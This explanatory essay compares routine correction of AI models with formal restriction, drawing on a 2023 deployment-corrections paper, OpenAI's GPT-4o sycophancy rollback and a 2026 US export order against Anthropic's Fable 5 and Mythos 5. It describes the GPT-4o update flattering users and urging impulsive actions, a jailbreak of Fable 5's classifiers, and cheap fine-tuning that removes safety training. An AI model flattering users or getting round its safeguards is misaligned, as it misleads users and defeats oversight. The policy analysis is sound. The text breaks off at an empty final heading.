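# Restricting dangerous AI models while keeping routine correction separate

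## Restricting a model and correcting a model

After building an AI model, a developer mostly does routine maintenance, such as monitoring how people use it, collecting complaints, fixing faults and retraining it. Occasionally, someone decides that a particular model is too dangerous to leave as it is, and blocks its release, cuts off some of its users, disables an ability or withdraws it entirely. Some laws, bills and company policies separate these restrictions from maintenance, and set a higher threshold and a more formal procedure for withdrawing a model than for repairing one. Product regulation is similar in that a car maker, for example, can improve a part without anyone ordering a recall. Whether this separation suits AI depends on what a model is and how much control the developer keeps over it after release.

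### What there is to restrict

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, ranks the ways of sharing a model from closed to open. The most closed models can be used only inside the company that made them. Others can be used through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model that stays on the host's servers. Open-weight models are more open, because anyone may download their weights.

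The step from API access to downloadable weights matters most for restriction. The host of a closed model can push a fix to every user at once. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which hinders casual misusers considerably but determined ones much less. Theft of a closed model's weights would cause the same loss of control, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

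Altering weights is also far cheaper than producing them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse requests for weapon designs, for example, and other people can use it to undo that training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced models, cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. It also cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning API. The developer of a closed model can at least turn off that API.

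Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, so that the new model acquires similar abilities without sharing any weights. A restriction on every copy and fine-tuned version of a model might not cover models distilled from it, so a law that restricts a model has to specify whether it includes them.

Some protections are outside the model's weights. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. It works only on requests and answers that pass through it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that anyone who holds the weights can "trivially disable or bypass" such add-ons. For the same reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers judge an open-weight model by what it could do after malicious fine-tuning, though it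 acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to estimate this rigorously.

The classifier is part of the product built on a model, and lawyers have had some trouble distinguishing the two. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) compared definitions from academic papers and from regulatory and technical documents, and found that "AI model" was much less well defined than "AI system". They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, meaning the layout of the computation, and that a system adds other components, including an interface. Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act (reproduced on the *AI Act Documents* site) makes the same distinction.

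The effect of a regulatory measure depends on whether it targets a model or a service built on it. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data for training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the ban applied to the service, while the disputed data may have stayed embedded in the underlying model, GPT-3.5. A measure aimed at a model can instead reach too far, since one model may support hundreds of products that have nothing wrong with them.

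### Where correction ends and restriction begins

Routine correction is everyday work that leaves the model in use: monitoring, incident reports, patches, retraining, and rollbacks to an earlier version. Exceptional restriction goes further by limiting one named model's release, users or capabilities, or by ending its use. The same technique can serve either purpose. For example, if a company's engineers add a classifier for questions about viruses because testers found some worrying answers, and can loosen it next week if it blocks too many biology students, they are doing routine correction. If a regulator instead required the same classifier as a condition of leaving the model on the market, it would be an exceptional restriction, because the company could not change it without permission.

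Restricting a model differs from correcting it in how much evidence is needed, who decides, and whether the decision binds anyone. A product team can make a correction on a hunch that the new version will be better, and can reverse it the same way. A restriction rests on a more serious finding, such as that the model has passed a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which stricter measures apply. A senior executive, a regulator or a court makes that finding, and the restriction holds until somebody with the authority lifts it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) similarly distinguishes audits that only describe a system from a permission to operate that an authority can revoke. When a company restricts its own model, the restriction may have no more legal force than a published promise, so the distinction has to rest on the threshold and the seniority of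 the decision-maker.

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines several terms that apply to parts of this distinction. "Withdrawal" covers measures to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. "Recall" covers measures to get a system back from those who already use it, take it out of service, or disable it. "Post-market monitoring" is closer to routine correction. Providers collect and review experience from use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. A correction can therefore be large enough to raise again the question of whether the system may be on the market. The definitions of withdrawal and recall cover AI systems and do not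 mention models.

### The 2023 range of measures

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is an early and fairly complete account of what a developer can do to a model already in use. O'Brien, Ee and Williams expected that testing before release would miss some dangers, and that others would appear afterwards as users and researchers found ways to get more out of a model than its developer could. They adapted to AI the incident response plans that cybersecurity teams have long used, and grouped the possible measures into five classes.

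| Class of measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block individuals or groups; keep a list of approved users who retain access when everyone else loses it |
| Limits on frequency of access | Cap the prompts per hour, the number of users, or the number of applications that run on the model |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs such as malware or viral genome sequences; stop customers from fine-tuning; train a dangerous ability away; curb autonomous action |
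| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes applications; offer narrower versions of the model; cut its access to the web and other tools |
| Shutdown | Pull the model from the market; power off the servers; destroy the model; bar its return until an independent review approves |

The paper expected developers to combine these measures. Outside auditors might keep full access, including the right to fine-tune, while everyone else loses that right and some of the model's generality. The paper's worked example concerns a biological weapon. When clear evidence emerges that somebody has used the model to design a new pathogen, the company calls an emergency meeting and decides to limit the model to an approved list of safety-critical users. Everyone else goes back to the previous generation of model until the company has closed the gap in its safeguards or removed the ability.

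O'Brien and colleagues recommended a low threshold for mild responses, such as output filtering, and a high one for shutdown. Separating restriction from correction rests on the same principle, but in their scheme the severity rises gradually and a single process inside the company covers everything from preparation and monitoring to execution and recovery. A security team decides on the response or refers the decision to executives. Government agencies are informed and may help, but they do not normally give the order. O'Brien and colleagues left open who else should share the authority to act, and they did not propose the scheme for open-weight models, where they considered such restrictions largely unenforceable.

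A year later, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which describes the 2023 paper as earlier work by the same researchers, restated the five classes as a spectrum and stressed that they depend on thresholds and continuous logging. More recent proposals apply similar grading before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would base how openly a developer may release a model's weights on demonstrated safety and context, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would assign levels of access and capability. Grading before release is hard to avoid for open-weight models, because the developer no longer controls every copy once the weights are released.

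### A routine correction: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's reversal of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, shows how routine correction works and how it can fail. The update made the model flatter its users, a fault researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

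The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. After watching early use over the weekend, it decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the product gives the model, which reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates the first public statement to late on 29 April, and a fuller account followed on 2 May.

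The fault came from training. OpenAI had added a new reward signal, a score that steers the model during training, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had given good results. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the good results over the testers' doubts.

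Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. In some cases it would add a trial phase for volunteers. It also said that faults such as hallucination and deception could now block a launch, even on qualitative evidence. Until then, its blocking tests had dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and it had used measurements of those faults more to track progress than to block launches. This account of OpenAI's internal decisions comes from the company, though the rollback was public.

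The episode was routine by the tests of evidence, decision-maker and legal effect. Nobody had to prove that the model was dangerous, no outside authority took part, and OpenAI remained free to try again. The new power to block a launch is also routine, because blocking an update leaves the previous version in service. Still, it is hard to call the fault trivial, given the size of the audience and OpenAI's own concern about mental health. A quick, informal correction worked because OpenAI controlled every copy in use and had a better version to restore.

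### Arguments for and against separation

The general arguments about separating restriction from correction rest largely on analogy, invented scenarios and modest incidents such as this one. They amount to claims about what happens when somebody restricts a real model, so they can be tested against real restrictions.

A bad patch does limited harm if the next one can undo it. A mistaken shutdown may break the applications that other companies have built on the model, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries it could lead to deaths or large economic losses. A change to a system prompt doesn't need a hearing, but people who could lose that much from a shutdown can fairly ask to see strong evidence and to appeal to someone other than the official who ordered it.

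Emergencies do not leave time to gather strong evidence. In one scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, a model starts giving many users answers unrelated to their questions. At about five in the morning, with the chief executive asleep, the leader of the security team shuts the model down without knowing the cause. A rule that required proof first would have kept the model running. The paper mentions a possible solution in its discussion of Covid-19 vaccine trials. If the company or an independent safety board found a participant's illness concerning, the trial paused before anyone knew whether the vaccine had caused it. The board investigated, and regulators reviewed its recommendation on whether to restart. Under a similar rule for models, weak evidence would justify a short stop, and a longer stop would require stronger evidence. Restarting can still be slow. AstraZeneca needed the consent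 of regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

Supporters of separation can also argue that correcting a model requires keeping it in use. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery, and a weekend of ordinary use exposed it. Full shutdown ends that kind of observation, which is a reason to prefer measures that leave some users connected. In the early-morning scenario, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except an approved list of essential users, and the security team learns from the strange answers they keep receiving that something has hijacked their requests. But the decisive discovery, that the model itself was responsible, comes from technical tests after the shutdown. A developer can keep studying a withdrawn model unless somebody has deleted it, so a shutdown removes some, but not all, of the ways to find faults.

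Withdrawing a model can also leave work to do outside the laboratory. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes the risk-scoring algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used on childcare benefits until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and in 2021 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. That system was far simpler than a frontier model, but harm needs follow-up after a system is switched off, whatever the system's size.

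Requiring legal approval for routine corrections would also delay them. If OpenAI had needed a regulator's consent to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, users would have had the flattering version for longer. And if every change in behaviour needed approval, a legal process designed for rare and grave cases would be crowded with minor ones.

One argument against separation is that restriction and correction draw on the same evidence. The triggers that O'Brien and colleagues propose for drastic measures depend on everyday monitoring through logs of use, reports from users and outside researchers, and repeated tests of updated models. An authority that never sees this material will learn of a danger late, perhaps only after it has caused harm. Separate procedures therefore need a way to share findings, and somebody has to decide how serious a finding must be before it is shared. People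 will start to ignore alarms if that threshold is too low and miss a catastrophe if it is too high. Sharing findings may also lead developers to report less, since they have a reason to withhold information that could get their model banned.

Correction creates a further difficulty because a finding that a model is dangerous or safe applies to the version tested, and retraining changes the model. In the year after launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to it, each with new training, and concluded from the April failure that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Retraining may remove the danger, and with it the grounds for the restriction, or it may introduce a new fault, which is why O'Brien and colleagues count unassessed incremental updates among the sources of catastrophic risk.

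A change can make a model more dangerous without altering its weights. In another of their scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. Programs that run the model in a continuous loop, which had kept stalling at the old limit, become practical, and somebody uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. Anyone who restricts a model by name has to decide which versions and settings the name covers, and who will judge the repaired version.

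## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two AI models by name, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after the San Francisco company Anthropic released them. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) called the order the US government's most significant intervention to date in an AI company's operations. The order lasted less than three weeks and ended after Anthropic trained a new safety classifier and made promises about future models.

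### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April 2026. It gave access only to a limited group of companies and institutions because it thought the model's skill at finding software flaws made wider release too risky. It provides this access through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program for defensive cybersecurity. By early June, about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft.

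On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model and differ in the safeguards around it. Fable 5's classifiers block requests that could help an attacker, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has fewer of these protections, so its safety depends more on Anthropic's choice of users.

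Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, any weakness in Fable 5's safeguards could matter a great deal. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep ordinary Fable 5 users from those abilities. Anthropic also warned at launch that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around its safeguards.

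### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. Until further notice, the company would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to the Mythos or Fable models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but did not say why the restriction was necessary. Bloomberg News saw a copy of the letter, and The Straits Times published its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

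Export controls usually govern goods, software and technical information that leave a country. They also cover "deemed exports", which the law firm Steptoe explains as giving a foreign national access inside the United States, treated as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a French student in Boston as well as a customer in Paris, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

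The order did not bar Americans from using the models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its other models stayed available. In the terms used by O'Brien and colleagues (2023), a limit on users had become a shutdown. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allows that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

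The department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), uses this kind of letter, known as an "is-informed" letter, to tell one company privately that it needs an additional licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

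Mayer Brown's lawyers considered this use of the law new in several ways. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. BIS had also said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS had none. The order also turned a rule about the military intelligence services of particular countries into a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike the order down, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

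Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had also regulated the export of models. But it generally exempted emerging technologies from the rule on deemed exports, he said, because of the effect on American business.

Accounts differ on whether the government asked Anthropic to act before sending the letter. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October that the government had found that the model was jailbroken, that Anthropic refused to pull it back, and that the company was under export controls within two hours. Neither of Anthropic's two published accounts mentions a request to withdraw the model. If Michael is right, officials sought a voluntary withdrawal before they used compulsion, and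 the order was less abrupt than it looked, though two hours is still very little time to settle a disagreement about a technical finding.

### The Amazon finding

The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to an Axios report that Steptoe cites, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials.

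Most of the published detail about the finding comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing it down. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. In a longer account on 30 June, it said that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also said that every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of the exploit.

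The press reports that Mayer Brown summarised were more alarming. According to them, the bypass unlocked Fable 5's unrestricted abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them. Anthropic's post does not reproduce the Amazon report or detail the company's own comparison, so outsiders have to take the result on trust.

Even if the comparison is right, it covers only what the Amazon researchers got out of the model. An official might reasonably worry about what somebody more persistent could get with the same method. Anthropic's reply depends on how it sets its classifiers, which deliberately block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within the margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous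 behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in the minor category, and said that as of 30 June nobody had found a universal one.

Anthropic fixed the problem anyway, working with the government to train a new classifier that recognises the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promised to reduce these false alarms but published no figure for them, which makes it hard to judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

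The closest thing to an outside opinion comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. Its researchers tried both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source for this, and does not say whether CAISI reached its view of the old safeguards before or after the order. If the report is accurate, it is awkward for the department, which shut down a product whose safeguards its own researchers rate highly. The order could still have been right, because very good safeguards might be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model.

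### Four criteria for a safeguard failure

Part of the problem was the lack of an agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria, two about what an attacker gains and two about how soon the jailbreak could cause real-world harm. Anthropic did not score the Amazon finding in its post, but its description suggests roughly how the finding would rate.

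| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon finding, on Anthropic's description |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond widely available tools, including weaker models | Low, because weaker models produced the same results |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks the same technique works for | Low, because the technique was narrow |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Unclear: the prompting was simple, but a list of minor flaws is some way from an attack |
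| Discoverability | How easily somebody could obtain the technique | Unclear: the report was private, but other people may hit on a simple technique by themselves |

The result depends mostly on capability gain. A technique that anyone can find and use does little harm if it yields only what a free tool already provides. If the press reports were right, and this technique gave access to abilities that no other public model had, the same simplicity would make it very dangerous. The four criteria identify what the two sides needed to settle, but the two sides could not have settled it without shared test results.

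Measuring capability gain against existing tools also means that, as weaker models improve, a jailbreak that would have scored high one year will score low the next, even though the harm it permits is the same or greater. This is partly reasonable, because blocking one product achieves little when an attacker can use another. But general progress in the industry would then lower the score of every failure, and the standard would apply to the companies drafting it.

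The proposal also does not say what score would justify taking a model off the market. Anthropic promised to start preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one being used to devastate power grids or banking systems. It also set up a team to watch for reports around the clock and a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. All of this is routine correction. A government that wanted to use the scores would have to add its own threshold for intervening.

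### How the order ended

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, later met Lutnick and other senior officials. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept a low profile, and people familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this had reduced friction. Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with the government's security concerns.

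The government first eased the order on Friday 26 June, for Mythos 5, the product with fewer safeguards. Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners. Reddie quotes the operative wording, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the recipients as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The letter left the restriction on Fable 5 unchanged. Easing the restriction on Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government cared most about who could reach the underlying model, since it could check a list of organisations but not the whole public.

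On Tuesday 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both products. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's explanation, which cited the Bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means technology ending up with the wrong user. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that, according to another letter from Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models and to inform it of any malicious activity. DW reported that Anthropic also committed to detecting and addressing security risks proactively. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

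Anthropic also published its own commitments. It will give government partners early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the partners can test both before a broad release. It will also report significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) confirms in *Fortune* that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government on extending Mythos 5 to the rest of the Glasswing partners, although it no longer needed a licence for this.

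The main technical change between 12 June and 1 July was a retrained classifier. Engineers retrain classifiers routinely, and Anthropic had said before the order that it expected people to find jailbreaks that it would have to fix. Its account describes no change to the underlying model. The exceptional restriction therefore ended mainly because of a routine correction, although the promises about future models went well beyond the fault in the Amazon report. How much weight officials gave to each is uncertain. The day after the partial approval, Wingrove and Metz wrote that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government.

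The repair was a condition of release, so it had to continue while the restriction was in force, but the order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using either model without a licence. The letter of 26 June exempted them for Mythos 5, but the restriction on their use of Fable 5, the product with the faulty safeguard, remained until 30 June. Anthropic has not said in either of its accounts whether this slowed the repair. Exempting the people doing the repair from the start would have avoided the risk of delay, with little loss of security if they were already trusted with the model.

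### The 2 June executive order and GPT-5.6 Sol

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a much less restrictive executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures their cybersecurity abilities. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models.

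That last provision is hard to reconcile with what happened to Fable 5. Formally there is no contradiction, because Commerce relied on export law rather than the executive order, and because the licence concerned foreign nationals. In practice, nobody could use the model until the government was satisfied with it. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports.

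OpenAI limited the release of its next model without a legal order. On 26 June, the day of the partial approval for Mythos 5, it announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, and two smaller models. At the government's request, it offered them at first to only a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model did not cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model had found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still considered a phased release sensible because of the model's large advance in ability and the limits of any benchmark.

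It is less clear who chose the partners. OpenAI said it had "shared" their participation with the government. Wingrove and Metz wrote that the government had approved them, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* also describes access as limited to organisations the US government had approved. The difference matters because approving the list, unlike receiving it, lets the government decide which companies get a commercial and defensive advantage over others. The executive order provides for the two sides to select partners together, but the framework did not yet exist in June.

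OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to this kind of access process becoming "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It described the preview as a short-term step towards a repeatable process. The public release began on Thursday 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026). Before the release, OpenAI kept testing its safeguards and collected partners' complaints about unnecessary blocks, so correction continued with real users, though far fewer of them. OpenAI later restricted another model, GPT-6 Astra, under its own safety policy.

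The informal request to OpenAI had nearly the same effect as the order to Anthropic for anyone outside the small group of partners. It was also harder to contest, because it produced no decision that a customer could challenge, whereas the letter to Anthropic cited statutes, named a licence procedure and led to a lawsuit within weeks.

### The security case and its critics

The government gave its reasons slowly and mostly in general terms. Thomas and colleagues described a concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries could misuse advanced models. S&P Global (2026) reports that when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, was questioned about the order at a House hearing in July, he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had complained to the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation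 of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments.

There is a serious argument for the order. Anthropic had described the underlying model as more dangerous in an attacker's hands than any other, and had released it to the public with safeguards that it admitted were imperfect. If someone had found a way around them, each day of delay might have given hostile intelligence services access to the model. A cautious regulator in that position would order a temporary halt on incomplete evidence, like the pauses in the Covid-19 vaccine trials. Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted much of the legal reasoning, but accepted that the public record gave some factual basis for the fear about foreign military intelligence. The order also had support from a Democrat, Senator Mark Kelly, who said that he agreed with the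 administration and found the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

Many security specialists thought the order did more harm than the jailbreak could have done. Alex Stamos and other security leaders wrote in an open letter that it had taken the best models away from defenders with no real risk to justify it. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, cites Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who called the move baffling. The ban covered close allies, many of whom were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. If Anthropic's comparison is correct, at least one Chinese model could already produce everything in the Amazon report, so taking Fable 5 away from foreigners did not deny them any capability the report had demonstrated.

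In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it did so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of advanced models by qualified third parties. The company later supported court orders to block unsafe deployments in a proposal to California. In June it objected to the evidence and the procedure, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases, because every safeguard in the industry is open to some narrow jailbreak.

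Kessler confirmed that the is-informed letter had no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not require their formal approval. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Skipping review let the Commerce Department move quickly on 12 June, but it also meant that no other department had to examine the evidence in the following weeks, when there was time.

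### Talk of using export controls again

Administration officials have since treated the June order as a precedent. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of their models if they ignored the path in the executive order. A developer that declines to join the voluntary framework therefore risks a licence requirement on its next model.

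Michael was more direct on 19 October. By then he was a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, with responsibility for the government's relations with AI companies and for how they report incidents. When asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, he said they were and cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of technology. He also mentioned Justice Department enforcement among the executive branch's other tools.

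The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took these remarks as a warning. It objects that the executive can declare a model dangerous without meeting a published threshold, applying set criteria or giving public reasons, and that the company has nowhere to appeal. A president could use this power to punish a company for being uncooperative or for producing answers he considers biased. Cato regards those answers as speech protected by the First Amendment. It also suspects that supposedly voluntary agreements are not voluntary when a company that refuses to sign faces undisclosed penalties.

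The central complaint is sound, though some of the criticism is too strong as a description of the June order, which cited a statute and a regulation and which a customer did challenge in court. Neither provision sets out how dangerous a model must be, or how badly its safeguards must fail, before Commerce may act against it, and Lutnick's letter did not do so either. Without a stated reason, Anthropic had to guess what it was supposed to repair, and a judge would have little to review. The executive order's classified benchmark may eventually supply a threshold, but the public cannot see it, and it measures what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work. Michael's criterion of cooperation is broader still, since a company can be uncooperative without its model being dangerous.

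In November BIS issued a formal rule on remote access, but it covers computing hardware. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes controls on the remote use of advanced chips and servers through data centres in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had extended export controls to model weights. The Trump administration had chosen not to enforce that earlier rule. The new rule also lets BIS impose licence requirements on data-centre transactions by notifying a company individually, the method Lutnick had used against Anthropic.

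## OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 without a published standard for how dangerous a model must be to justify restrictions. OpenAI has published such a standard for its own models since December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September 2026, the company announced that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was its first model to cross the highest cybersecurity threshold. Two days later it began releasing the model but reserved the strongest hacking abilities for vetted users. By the end of the month it had shelved the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how that model behaved in tests.

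### From test results to a restriction

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the acceleration of AI research. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A "High" model makes existing ways of causing severe harm significantly easier, and a "Critical" model creates an unprecedented way of causing it.

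| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writes working exploits without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, to a standard that version 2 does not specify |
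| Inside the company | Strong security controls, and safeguards against the model acting on its own before large-scale internal use | Safeguards throughout development; until OpenAI has specified them, "halt further development" |

OpenAI starts with automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, uses the results to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. If it has crossed one, a second report lists each way severe harm could occur, the safeguards against it and the remaining risk. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.

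OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee makes the final decision. He or his designee also appoints the group's members and chair, and may decide without waiting for the group's advice. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. Commerce had no comparable written procedure in June, but everyone with a vote in OpenAI's procedure belongs to the company.

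### The August pause

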